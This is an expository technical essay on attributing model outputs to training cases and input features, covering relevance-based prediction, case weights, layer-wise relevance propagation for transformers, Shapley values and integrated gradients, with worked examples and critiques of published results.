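The forecast is the sum of each outcome yᵢ times its weight. The 1/N parts of the weights contribute the average outcome ȳ. The relevance parts contribute (xₜ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ c, where c is the sum of (xᵢ − m)yᵢ divided by N − 1, which is the covariance of the features with the outcome. S⁻¹c is the formula for the regression coefficients, so the forecast is ȳ plus the coefficients times the difference between the present features xₜ and their average m.

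Czasonis and colleagues take the equality as evidence that their definition of relevance isn't arbitrary, which seems fair. But the equality also weakens their claim that regression "is silent about how each observation informs the prediction", because their proof gives a weight for every case in any regression. If a list of weighted cases makes a forecast transparent, then regression is transparent in that sense too.

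### Dropping cases, measuring fit, averaging over subsets

The method departs from regression when it drops cases of low relevance. Regression assumes that opposite circumstances have opposite outcomes, which is why year A has a negative weight. If high interest rates raise unemployment but low ones do little to reduce it, the low-rate years distort the forecast. Dropping a case sets its relevance to zero, and the formula rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1. If the forecaster drops A and B, each still has a weight of 0.05, the other two years have weights of 0.25 and 0.65, and the forecast rises to 7.5%.

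The method decides how many cases to drop by calculating the fit of each forecast, defined as the squared correlation between the weights and the past outcomes. In the example, fit is 0.75 with all four years and 0.98 after dropping two, so the method would drop those two, though neither number means much with only four cases. Czasonis and colleagues stress that fit can be calculated before the outcome is known and differs from forecast to forecast, whereas a regression's usual R² describes its forecasts on average.

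A user who relies on fit alone, however, cannot tell when the present lies far outside past experience. Moving the present further from the average in the same direction stretches all the weights but leaves their correlation with the outcomes unchanged. An interest rate of 60% would therefore have the same fit as one of 6%, even though it would produce a forecast of 50% unemployment when all four years are included.

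The choice of variables matters as well as the choice of cases. The 2023 version of the method tries many combinations of the two and keeps the one with the best fit. In a simulation where the variables that mattered switched between two regimes, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the outcomes, compared with 0.54 for regression. The simulation suits the method well, since each regime had its own relevant cases and variables. Later versions average the forecasts from a grid of combinations, weighting each in proportion to its adjusted fit. This gives more weight to combinations with more variables and to those where the kept cases behave differently from the dropped ones.

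### The evidence from market volatility

Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington made the main comparison with neural networks in *A Transparent Alternative to Neural Networks with an Application to Predicting Volatility* (2024; journal version 2025). They used 14 market and economic variables to predict how much the S&P 500 share index would fluctuate from day to day over the next quarter. They made monthly forecasts from the end of 1999 to September 2023 and updated the training data every five years. Because 14 variables form 16,383 subsets, each forecast used a sample of 115 cells, 100 of them chosen at random.

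| Method | Correlation with outcomes | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Relevance-based prediction, all forecasts | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Relevance-based prediction, half with the higher fit | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Network, 1 layer of 1,000 units | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Network, 1 layer of 100 units | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Network, 10 layers of 100 units | 0.54 | 0.53 |
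| Network, 10 layers of 10 units | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Relevance-based prediction roughly matched the best network, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. Czasonis and colleagues add that the half of the method's forecasts with the highest fit beat the best network. That comparison is unfair because it sets the method's forecasts for selected dates against the network's forecasts for all dates. The selected dates may have been easier to predict, and the network's errors on them may have been smaller too.

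In *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models*, de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues, students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, compared ways of predicting the index's volatility a month ahead. Their work is only partly independent, because Kritzman teaches at the school and they thank Turkington for a guest lecture. They trained the models on data from 1980–2013 and tested them on 2014–2025. Averaging over several cells explained 21% of the variation in the test period, compared with 9% for linear regression. A single cell with every variable and half the cases did worse than always forecasting the average, as did a recurrent neural network, which had about 26,000 weights to fit to some 300 data points. The students infer that the method's advantage comes more from combining sets of variables than from dropping irrelevant cases. The method was also slow, with a single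 cell taking about eight minutes to make its forecasts in a sample of 1,000 observations.

Most of the other applications are also in finance, such as predicting the returns on investment factors and the correlation between stocks and bonds. Kritzman has also applied the method to US presidential elections and basketball.

### How much the weights tell a reader

A forecast averaged over thousands of cells can still be read, because an average of weighted averages is another weighted average. Each past case ends up with one weight, and applying these weights to the past outcomes gives exactly the forecast. The forecast of January 2008, which was 1.3% against an outcome of 1.4%, had 225 weights. Czasonis and colleagues show the three largest, which were 5% for October 1987, after that month's stock market crash, and 3% each for October 1990 and November 1987.

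Those three months supply about 0.18 of the 1.3 points and the other 222 supply the rest, so the short list leaves out most of the forecast. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a neural network built to predict from weighted training cases. It sensibly proposes leaving cases off a short list if no change in their labels could alter the predicted label. A forecast of a number has no such cut-off, because every case moves it slightly.

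The weights also don't show how the forecast would change if a case were removed. In the unemployment example, year D contributes 0.55 × 9, or 4.95, of the 7.1 points. But if the forecaster deletes D and recalculates, the forecast falls by only 2 points, to 5.1, because the average, the covariance and all the other weights also change. Both figures are correct, but this drop, the leave-one-out effect, measures something different from D's contribution to the original forecast.

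Finding out why October 1987 got 5% is harder still, because the figure depends on 115 cells, each with its own variables, threshold and fit. Czasonis and colleagues report an importance for each variable, which is the average adjusted fit of the cells that include it minus that of the cells that don't. This measures how much a variable adds to reliability, not whether it pushed the forecast up or down. Most readers will probably fall back on what they know about 1987, but the method had only 14 numbers for that month and no record that a crash had occurred.

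The list is still useful for checking a forecast, even if it doesn't explain the whole forecast. Czasonis and colleagues suggest that when a forecast looks odd, an analyst should examine its most relevant cases. The analyst may find a data error or a reason to discount one of the cases.

### Recovering case weights from ordinary models

Czasonis and colleagues also say that neural networks make it impossible to see how an observation affects a prediction. But Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) show in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* that an analyst can recover case weights from many networks after training. If the last layer just takes a weighted sum, the analyst can use the outputs of the last hidden layer as features in a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Like any linear regression, it yields a weight for each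 training case. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report that this regression reproduces the network's forecasts with more than 99% accuracy.

The procedure for random forests is more direct. Each tree sorts the new case into a group of training cases and predicts their average outcome, so a case in a group of ten gets a weight of one tenth from that tree. The final weights are averages over all the trees, and none are negative. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves that a version of these weights exactly reproduces the forest's prediction for each training case when only the trees that were not trained on that case are used. Random forests, like relevance-based prediction, can also provide a measure of confidence before the outcome is known. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) averages a forest's errors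 on the training cases closest to a new one. For one badly predicted case, that average was 36.67, twice the 18.27 for the whole training set.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply the idea to US economic forecasts, where it has a practical advantage over Shapley values. Shapley values would divide the forecast among 1,732 input variables, many of them closely correlated. The training data cover only 235 quarters, and economists know what happened in most of them.

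The weights helped diagnose one failure. Inflation in the third quarter of 2020 was 4.5%, but every model's forecast was lower, some as low as −5%. The models had put heavy weight on the end of 2008, when oil prices also collapsed, and some had treated early 2020 as the opposite of the inflationary late 1970s. Removing these inferences brought the forecasts much closer to the actual figure. In early 2021, boosted trees gave most weight to three decades of low inflation and predicted little change, while a network built around an economic theory of inflation gave more weight to the 1970s and predicted a rise.

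Such accounts are easy to believe even when the model forecasts poorly. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2026), in slides for a talk at the European Central Bank, report that the standard neural network's inflation errors for 2020–2024 were 1.5 times those of a simple forecast from past inflation. They also compare a standard linear model and a neural network for economic growth around the 2008 financial crisis. The two had equally small errors one quarter ahead but used past data very differently, since the linear model relied on large negative weights and the network used hardly any. There are no confidence bands for the weights yet.

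Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, uses case weights to explain the general behavior of models that turn a few variables into thousands and appear to predict stock returns successfully from only 12 months of data. He shows that their forecasts are close to a weighted average of the last 12 returns. Recent months tend to get the most weight because they resemble the present most. Trading on the forecasts therefore amounts to betting that recent trends will continue, and betting less when markets are volatile. Nagel considers the models' past success a coincidence. Because there are only 12 weights and a known rule produces them, a reader can work out roughly what such a model would forecast in a different month.

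## Tracing relevance back through a neural network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the features of its input, much as case weights divide a forecast among past cases. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to explain image classifiers, so their features were pixels and their explanations were heatmaps, with different colours for pixels that raised the score and pixels that lowered it.

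### Splitting the output layer by layer

LRP starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to its score. It then works backwards, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, until all the relevance has reached the inputs. Bach and colleagues' conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output score. Leave-one-out effects generally don't have this property.

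The basic rule splits a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the value of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight on its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance already assigned to k. The sum in the denominator runs over all the units that feed into k.

A small network shows how the rule works. Its inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and its hidden units again replace negative values by zero, a function called ReLU:

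h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

output = 2h₁ + h₂ = 5

Hidden units h₁ and h₂ contributed 2 and 3 of the output's 5 points, so their relevances are 2 and 3. Each hidden unit then passes its relevance on to the inputs.

| Hidden unit | Relevance | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Passed to x₁ | Passed to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 | 2 and −1 | 4 | −2 |
| h₂ | 3 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
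| Total | 5 | | 6 | −1 |

The input relevances are 6 and −1, which add up to 5. The negative sign means x₂ counted against the output. In an image, the signs can show which parts count for or against a class. When Bach and colleagues gave a network a handwritten 2 and traced its score for the digit 6, the lower part of the 2 had positive relevance. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, had enough negative relevance to make the whole score negative.

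Conservation alone does not determine how to split the relevance. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and note that many rules satisfy them, including some that make little sense. One of their examples divides the output in proportion to each contribution's absolute size. Near this input the small network's output equals 3x₁ − x₂, with contributions of 6 and −1, so that rule would give x₁ about 4.29 and x₂ about 0.71. The total is still 5, but the scores no longer show that x₂ lowered the output.

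### Gradient times input

Multiplying each input by its gradient is much simpler than the basic rule and gives the same answer here. The gradient of 3x₁ − x₂ is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the products are 6 and −1.

To see why, divide each unit's relevance by its value. The basic rule then becomes

Rⱼ/aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ (Rₖ/aₖ),

where the sum covers only units that are switched on, since a ReLU unit that is on has a value equal to the denominator in the basic rule. This is also how the chain rule calculates a gradient, layer by layer. At the output the ratio is 5/5, or 1, and so is the gradient of the output with respect to itself. The two calculations start from the same number and follow the same steps, so they agree in any ReLU network without biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's sum.

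Gradient times input and LRP can differ when the network has biases. If h₂ is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the output falls to 4, but the gradient doesn't change, so gradient times input still gives 6 and −1. The basic LRP rule above gives 5.33 and −1.33, which add up to 4. LRP can also include the bias in the denominator and give it its own share of the relevance. The two methods then agree again, but the inputs' relevances no longer add up to the output.

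LRP and gradient times input also differ for activation functions that flatten out, such as tanh. If a unit computes tanh(x) and x = 3, the output is 0.995 but the gradient is only about 0.01, so gradient times input gives x a score of about 0.03. LRP passes the full 0.995 back to x, since the unit has no other input.

Neither method matches leave-one-out, even in the small network. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, an effect of 4, but the relevance of x₁ is 6. The gradient is 3 only while x₁ is larger than x₂. Below that point, h₁ is off and the output falls by only 1 for each unit that x₁ decreases.

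### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule can give large scores to inputs that nearly cancel each other. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.9, h₁ is only 0.1 and contributes 0.2 to the output, but the rule passes a relevance of 4 from h₁ to x₁ and −3.8 to x₂. Many such pairs in a deep network can make a heatmap noisy. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) attributes much of the noise in gradient methods to "shattered gradients", which change erratically between similar inputs in deep networks. The basic rule has the same problem wherever it equals gradient times input.

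The epsilon rule suppresses weak or contradictory evidence by adding a small number ε of the same sign to the denominator. This also prevents division by zero. With ε = 1, h₁ in this example passes on about 0.36 and −0.35 instead of 4 and −3.8. The rest of its relevance disappears, so the rule does not conserve relevance exactly.

The gamma rule favours positive contributions. It replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺ in both the numerator and the denominator, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. Conservation still holds. Here are the scores for the original inputs, 2 and 1, with ε applied only at the hidden units.

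| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out, baseline 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

In this network, the gamma rule gives x₂ a positive score for any γ above 0.5, although removing x₂ would raise the output from 5 to 6. A smoother heatmap may therefore show the wrong sign for some features, at least if a negative score should mean that the feature lowered the output.

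Practitioners often mix rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule, with ε = 1, for the fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers. For the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, it uses the αβ rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. A doctor who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which of its features depend on these choices.

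### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an attention layer, the network updates each token by taking a weighted average of vectors, called values, calculated from the tokens. It calculates the weights too, by comparing a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another. The basic rule assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the attention weights and the values.

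Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed new rules for these layers in *AttnLRP*. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Gradient times input gives each factor a score of 2, so the total relevance doubles to 4. AttnLRP gives each factor a score of 1, so the total stays at 2. Shapley values with a baseline of zero would give the same scores as AttnLRP.

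Softmax, which turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1, is harder. If all the scores are zero, it still produces equal weights, and no input is responsible for them. AttnLRP uses the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′),

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ is the corresponding output and Rᵢ′ is the relevance arriving at that output. For inputs of 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first output, the rule passes 0.27 to the first input and nothing to the second. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.73 to a hidden bias and so count it as preserved, but none of it reaches the words.

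Normalisation layers divide a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size, so doubling all the numbers hardly changes the result. This makes the scores from gradient times input add up to almost zero. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

Even with these changes, LRP takes about as long as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of LRP to estimate which inputs a forecasting model depends on, and expresses the scores as the input times a modified gradient.

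Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods by replacing tokens or image patches with a baseline, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order. A method scores better when the gap between the two output curves is larger. The other methods included integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Another was CP-LRP, a 2022 method by Ali and colleagues that treats attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values.

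| Method | Vision transformer (ViT-B-16), ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

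AttnLRP scored highest in every column, but for images, nearly all of its improvement over the original CP-LRP came from the gamma rule, which raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules added only 0.13. They matter more in the language model, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no noise and did not use the gamma rule.

Achtibat and colleagues also ran a question-answering test, in which the highest-scoring token should lie within the marked answer. With the model Mixtral 8x7B, it did so 96% of the time for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. The test assumes that the model relies only on the marked words, which the researchers admit isn't entirely accurate.

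LRP results for transformers also depend on which version of LRP is used. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which together with attention make up most of a transformer.

### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so transformers need separate information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to the token's own vector at the start. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods lose the relevance belonging to these positions. Suppose one coordinate of a token's vector is 3, the position adds 1, and the sum of 4 receives a relevance of 8. The basic rule assigns 6 to the token and 2 to the position, so a method that reports only the token's score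 drops the 2.

Positions accounted for 16.75%, 22.39% and 9.22% of the relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. Other models, including the LLaMA family, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues calculate positional relevance in each layer and add it to the token's score.

In a tiny model built so that its output depends only on position, existing layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules give every token a relevance of zero, because the token weights are zero and the rules treat the positional terms as constants. This is a convincing argument for including positions, though the output of a real model rarely depends on position alone.

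The improvements are mostly small. On a removal test where higher is better, the method raised AttnLRP's score from 0.779 to 0.796 for LLaMA 2-7B on film reviews. For LLaMA 3-8B, it raised the score from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word. Bakish and colleagues claim a 51.41% reduction in one error measure for the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, but their table shows that reduction for positional relevance alone, and a 39% reduction for the full method. On images, the method did better than AttnLRP when the least relevant patches were removed first, but worse in half of the comparisons where the most relevant were removed first.

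The final scores also need not add up to the output, because Bakish and colleagues keep only the positive relevances when they combine those from different layers. For the same reason, the scores can't show that a word counted against the output. Bakish and colleagues object to earlier methods because dropping positions breaks conservation, but their own way of combining layers can break it too.

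### Disagreement with leave-one-out

Removal tests compare rankings of tokens, so they don't show whether any individual score is right. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores themselves with leave-one-out effects. It first shows that AttnLRP lacks implementation invariance, meaning it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

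Their proof uses the product x₁x₂x₃, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. One network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first. Working backwards, AttnLRP gives half of the 24 to x₃ and splits the other half equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. The other network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, and its scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives every input an effect of 24 in both networks, because setting any input to zero makes the output zero. If a network multiplied all three inputs in a single step, AttnLRP would give each a score of 8.

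You and colleagues then trained a small attention network without softmax on images of handwritten digits, and multiplied its matrices in two orders. The outputs were the same, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

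An ordinary transformer applies softmax between the two multiplications, so they cannot simply be regrouped. The proof shows that the rule is not implementation invariant, but it does not show how much this affects the scores of ordinary language models. The problem may matter more in practice as LRP software becomes more general. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that a programming library records while the model computes its output. This removes the need for special code for each type of model, but two programs that compute the same function can produce different graphs.

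For a more realistic comparison, You et al. used BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of single sentences (the SST data) and full film reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn to measure its leave-one-out effect, and also ran a removal test, in which a higher score is better.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Removal test, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal test, IMDB |
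|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, agrees with leave-one-out much better on single sentences but hardly better on full reviews. Most of the gain came from changing the middle and later layers. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error because it relies on a linear approximation that may fail when a whole token is removed. But CP-LRP also skips the rule that splits relevance between attention weights and values, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two rules. CP-LRP also gives a word no credit for directing attention to another word, even when that is why the word matters.

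### What could justify a rule

Agreement with leave-one-out is a good justification only if leave-one-out is the right standard, and the removal tests give reason to doubt that it is. On full reviews, leave-one-out scored less than half as high as either version of LRP. This is probably because a long review repeats its verdict, so removing one word barely changes the model's output. Masking words may also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which You and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study.

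Many of LRP's developers justify its rules mathematically, using deep Taylor decomposition. They approximate each operation with a linear function near a chosen reference point and take the relevances from its terms. The result depends on the reference point. AttnLRP uses the actual inputs for softmax but zero for normalisation, because using the actual inputs there would leave almost no relevance for the earlier layers. The derivation makes the assumptions explicit but gives no reason to prefer one reference point to another. Samek and colleagues, who include some of LRP's inventors, acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation or of the axioms it must satisfy.

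A defender of LRP could also reject implementation invariance. If the aim is to describe how a particular network reached its output, two networks that take different steps may deserve different explanations. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the scores for x₁x₂x₃. The networks do multiply in different orders, but that gives no reason to say that x₃ mattered twice as much as x₁ in one and half as much in the other. Those numbers come from the decision to split every product equally.

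The better justification for LRP is that it helps developers quickly find words likely to have the most effect on a model's output, which they can then check by removing those words. LRP needs one backward pass however long the text is, while leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token. For this purpose, a rule is good if the words it picks usually pass the check. LRP has already helped show that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. An applicant told that income accounts for 40% of a refusal needs more than a good ranking, because another defensible rule might have given a different percentage.

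### Relevance inside the network

LRP assigns relevance to every hidden unit as it works back to the inputs, so researchers can also use it to study a network's internal parts. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stops the backward pass partway to score attention heads, which run separate attention calculations in parallel. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to attribute outputs to a model's components.

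Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and other researchers introduced in 2023, restricts the backward pass to chosen hidden units. In the small network, tracing only the relevance that passes through h₁ gives 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, while tracing only h₂ gives 2 and 1. The ordinary score of −1 for x₂ is the sum of two opposite effects and does not show them separately. In an image classifier, the same procedure produces a separate heatmap for each chosen unit. Researchers work out what a unit stands for by looking at the images in which it was most relevant. The name they give the concept is their interpretation, and a unit that responds to both fur and grass, for example, may not have a good name.

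Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to apply a similar idea to Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". One of the units most relevant to this prediction, number 3948 in layer 17, was most active on sentences about cold. Another unit, in layer 18, was highly relevant when the model predicted "sweets" after a prompt about children and sugar. When the researchers switched off the first unit and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

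This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the units and the output changed in the direction they expected. But strongly amplifying a unit shows its effect at an unusual level of activity, which may differ from its effect in the original prediction. Because the researchers made both changes together, the candy-store answer also doesn't show how much "Arctic" depended on unit 3948. Switching off only that unit and measuring how much the probability of "Arctic" falls would test its relevance more directly.

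## Dividing an output among its inputs

Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME depend only on the function a network computes, whereas LRP also depends on the steps the network uses to compute it. For the product of 2, 3 and 4, Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give each factor 8 of the 24, whichever two factors the network multiplies first. But the three methods measure different properties of the function, and one can give a feature a positive score where another gives it a negative one.

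### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the earnings change when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible joining orders. To explain a model, analysts treat the features as the members and the output as the earnings.

Anna has blood values a = 2 and b = 4 and a score of 6. With a baseline of 0 for both features, the score is 0 when both are absent, −6 when only a is present, and 2 when only b is present.

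| Order | Added by a | Added by b |
|---|---|---|
| a first | −6 | 12 |
| b first | 4 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1 | 7 |

The Shapley values add up to 6, the difference between Anna's score and the baseline score. Leave-one-out gave 4 and 12, the amounts each feature adds when it joins last.

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

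where v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares. A feature that adds nothing to any set gets nothing. If v is the sum of two functions, each feature's share is the sum of its shares under those two functions.

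The proof breaks v into parts, each of which counts only when all the features in a particular group are present. In Anna's case, a alone is worth −6 and b alone is worth 2, for a sum of −4, but together they are worth 6, so the pair has its own part worth 10. The fourth condition allows each part to be divided separately, and the other three require an equal split within its group. So a gets −6 + 5 = −1 and b gets 2 + 5 = 7. Leave-one-out credits the whole 10 to each feature, which is why its effects add up to 16. In the alarm that sounds if either of two sensors fires, equal division gives each sensor half the credit, where leave-one-out gave both zero. The equal split is reasonable, since neither feature produces the extra 10 without the other, but it follows from the conditions, not from anything in the model.

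Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that consist of a starting value plus one score for each feature present, and prove that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores and the starting value add up to the output. Absent features score zero. The third property, consistency, means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's score does not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the theorem with fuller proofs. The theorem is sound, but it assumes someone has already decided what the output is when some features are absent.

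Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and 20 features have about a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a random sample of subsets or feature orderings. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly.

### What "absent" means

Suppose a model's output is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, equals x₁ throughout the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the case to be explained. The output is therefore 1 above its average, and an explanation must divide that 1 between the two features.

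When x₂ is known to be 1 and x₁ is absent, an analyst can fill in x₁ by drawing it from the data independently of x₂, which gives an average output of 0. The analyst can instead condition on x₂, in which case x₁ must also be 1 and the output is 1.

| Features known | Output, independent replacement | Output, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
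| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | **1 and 0** | **½ and ½** |

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend independent replacement. They distinguish a feature of the real object from the number someone enters into the algorithm. Even if two real features always have the same value, someone can enter different numbers for them, and then only x₁ affects the output. Independent replacement shows how changing the inputs affects the output, and calculating it requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the computer.

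Conditioning shows how the expected output changes as someone learns the features of a real case one by one. Its best-known defenders are Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object, as Sarpong and Commey report, that independent replacement runs the model on cases that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. For example, the model 6x₁ − 5x₂ gives the same output as the first model in every case that occurs, yet independent replacement gives the features scores of 6 and −5, while conditioning still gives each a half. Janzing and colleagues could fairly answer that raising x₁ alone by 1 does raise this model's output by 6. That matters to a developer who worries that one of two sensors will fail, but much less to a doctor who will never see a patient in whom the two values differ.

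*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) repeats another argument for conditioning, that it alone is consistent with the axioms of probability. This is a good argument if the scores are meant to describe what to expect in a real case, but a weak one against Janzing and colleagues, who ask what happens when someone overrides an input.

Conditioning has its own problems, since it gives credit to features that the model ignores, as it does to x₂ in the first model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example of a linear model in which a feature with a coefficient of zero scores as high as one the model uses. The analyst also has to estimate how the features depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), show that the results are highly sensitive to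 sparse data. Suppose an analyst conditions on exact matches and no two patients share a blood value. Any single value then identifies the patient and fixes the output, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does.

An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses applicants' sex needs independent replacement, which gives sex a score of zero if the formula ignores it. That zero is misleading if the auditor wants to know whether other features act as proxies for sex, and conditioning suits that question better.

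*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which measures a feature's total effect on the output, including its effect through other features. If x₂ causes x₁ in the world, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature gets half the credit. If x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ doesn't change x₁, and x₁ gets all the credit. This method requires the analyst to know which features cause which.

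Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning but assumed that the features were independent to make the calculation easier. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation should have been the definition. The disagreement continues. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as the standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend independent replacement as the default for tabular data, adding conditioning when features are meaningfully correlated. If a report gives "the Shapley value" of income without saying which method it used, readers can't tell what the number measures.

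### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves all the features together, in a straight line, from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. At each small step it multiplies the change in each feature by the gradient at that point, and it adds up the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

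Each feature's score measures how much of the change in output came through that feature along the line from x′ to x. Because the small changes add up to the whole change, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Averaging the gradient along the line also helps when the function flattens out. For tanh(x) at x = 3, gradient times input gives a score of 0.03, but integrated gradients gives the full 0.995.

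For Anna, the line from a baseline of 0 to her inputs passes through a = 1, b = 2 at the halfway point. Until then, a + b is below 3 and her score stays at 0. In the second half, a rises by 1 and b by 2. Each unit of either input adds 2 points to her score, so a is credited with 2 points and b with 4.

Shapley values assigned −1 to a for the same baseline. Their calculation includes the order in which a rises to 2 while b is still 0, which turns on the hidden unit that lowers the score whenever a exceeds b. Along the straight line, b is always twice a, so that unit never turns on. Which answer is more useful depends on whether a patient with a = 2 and b = 0 is worth considering.

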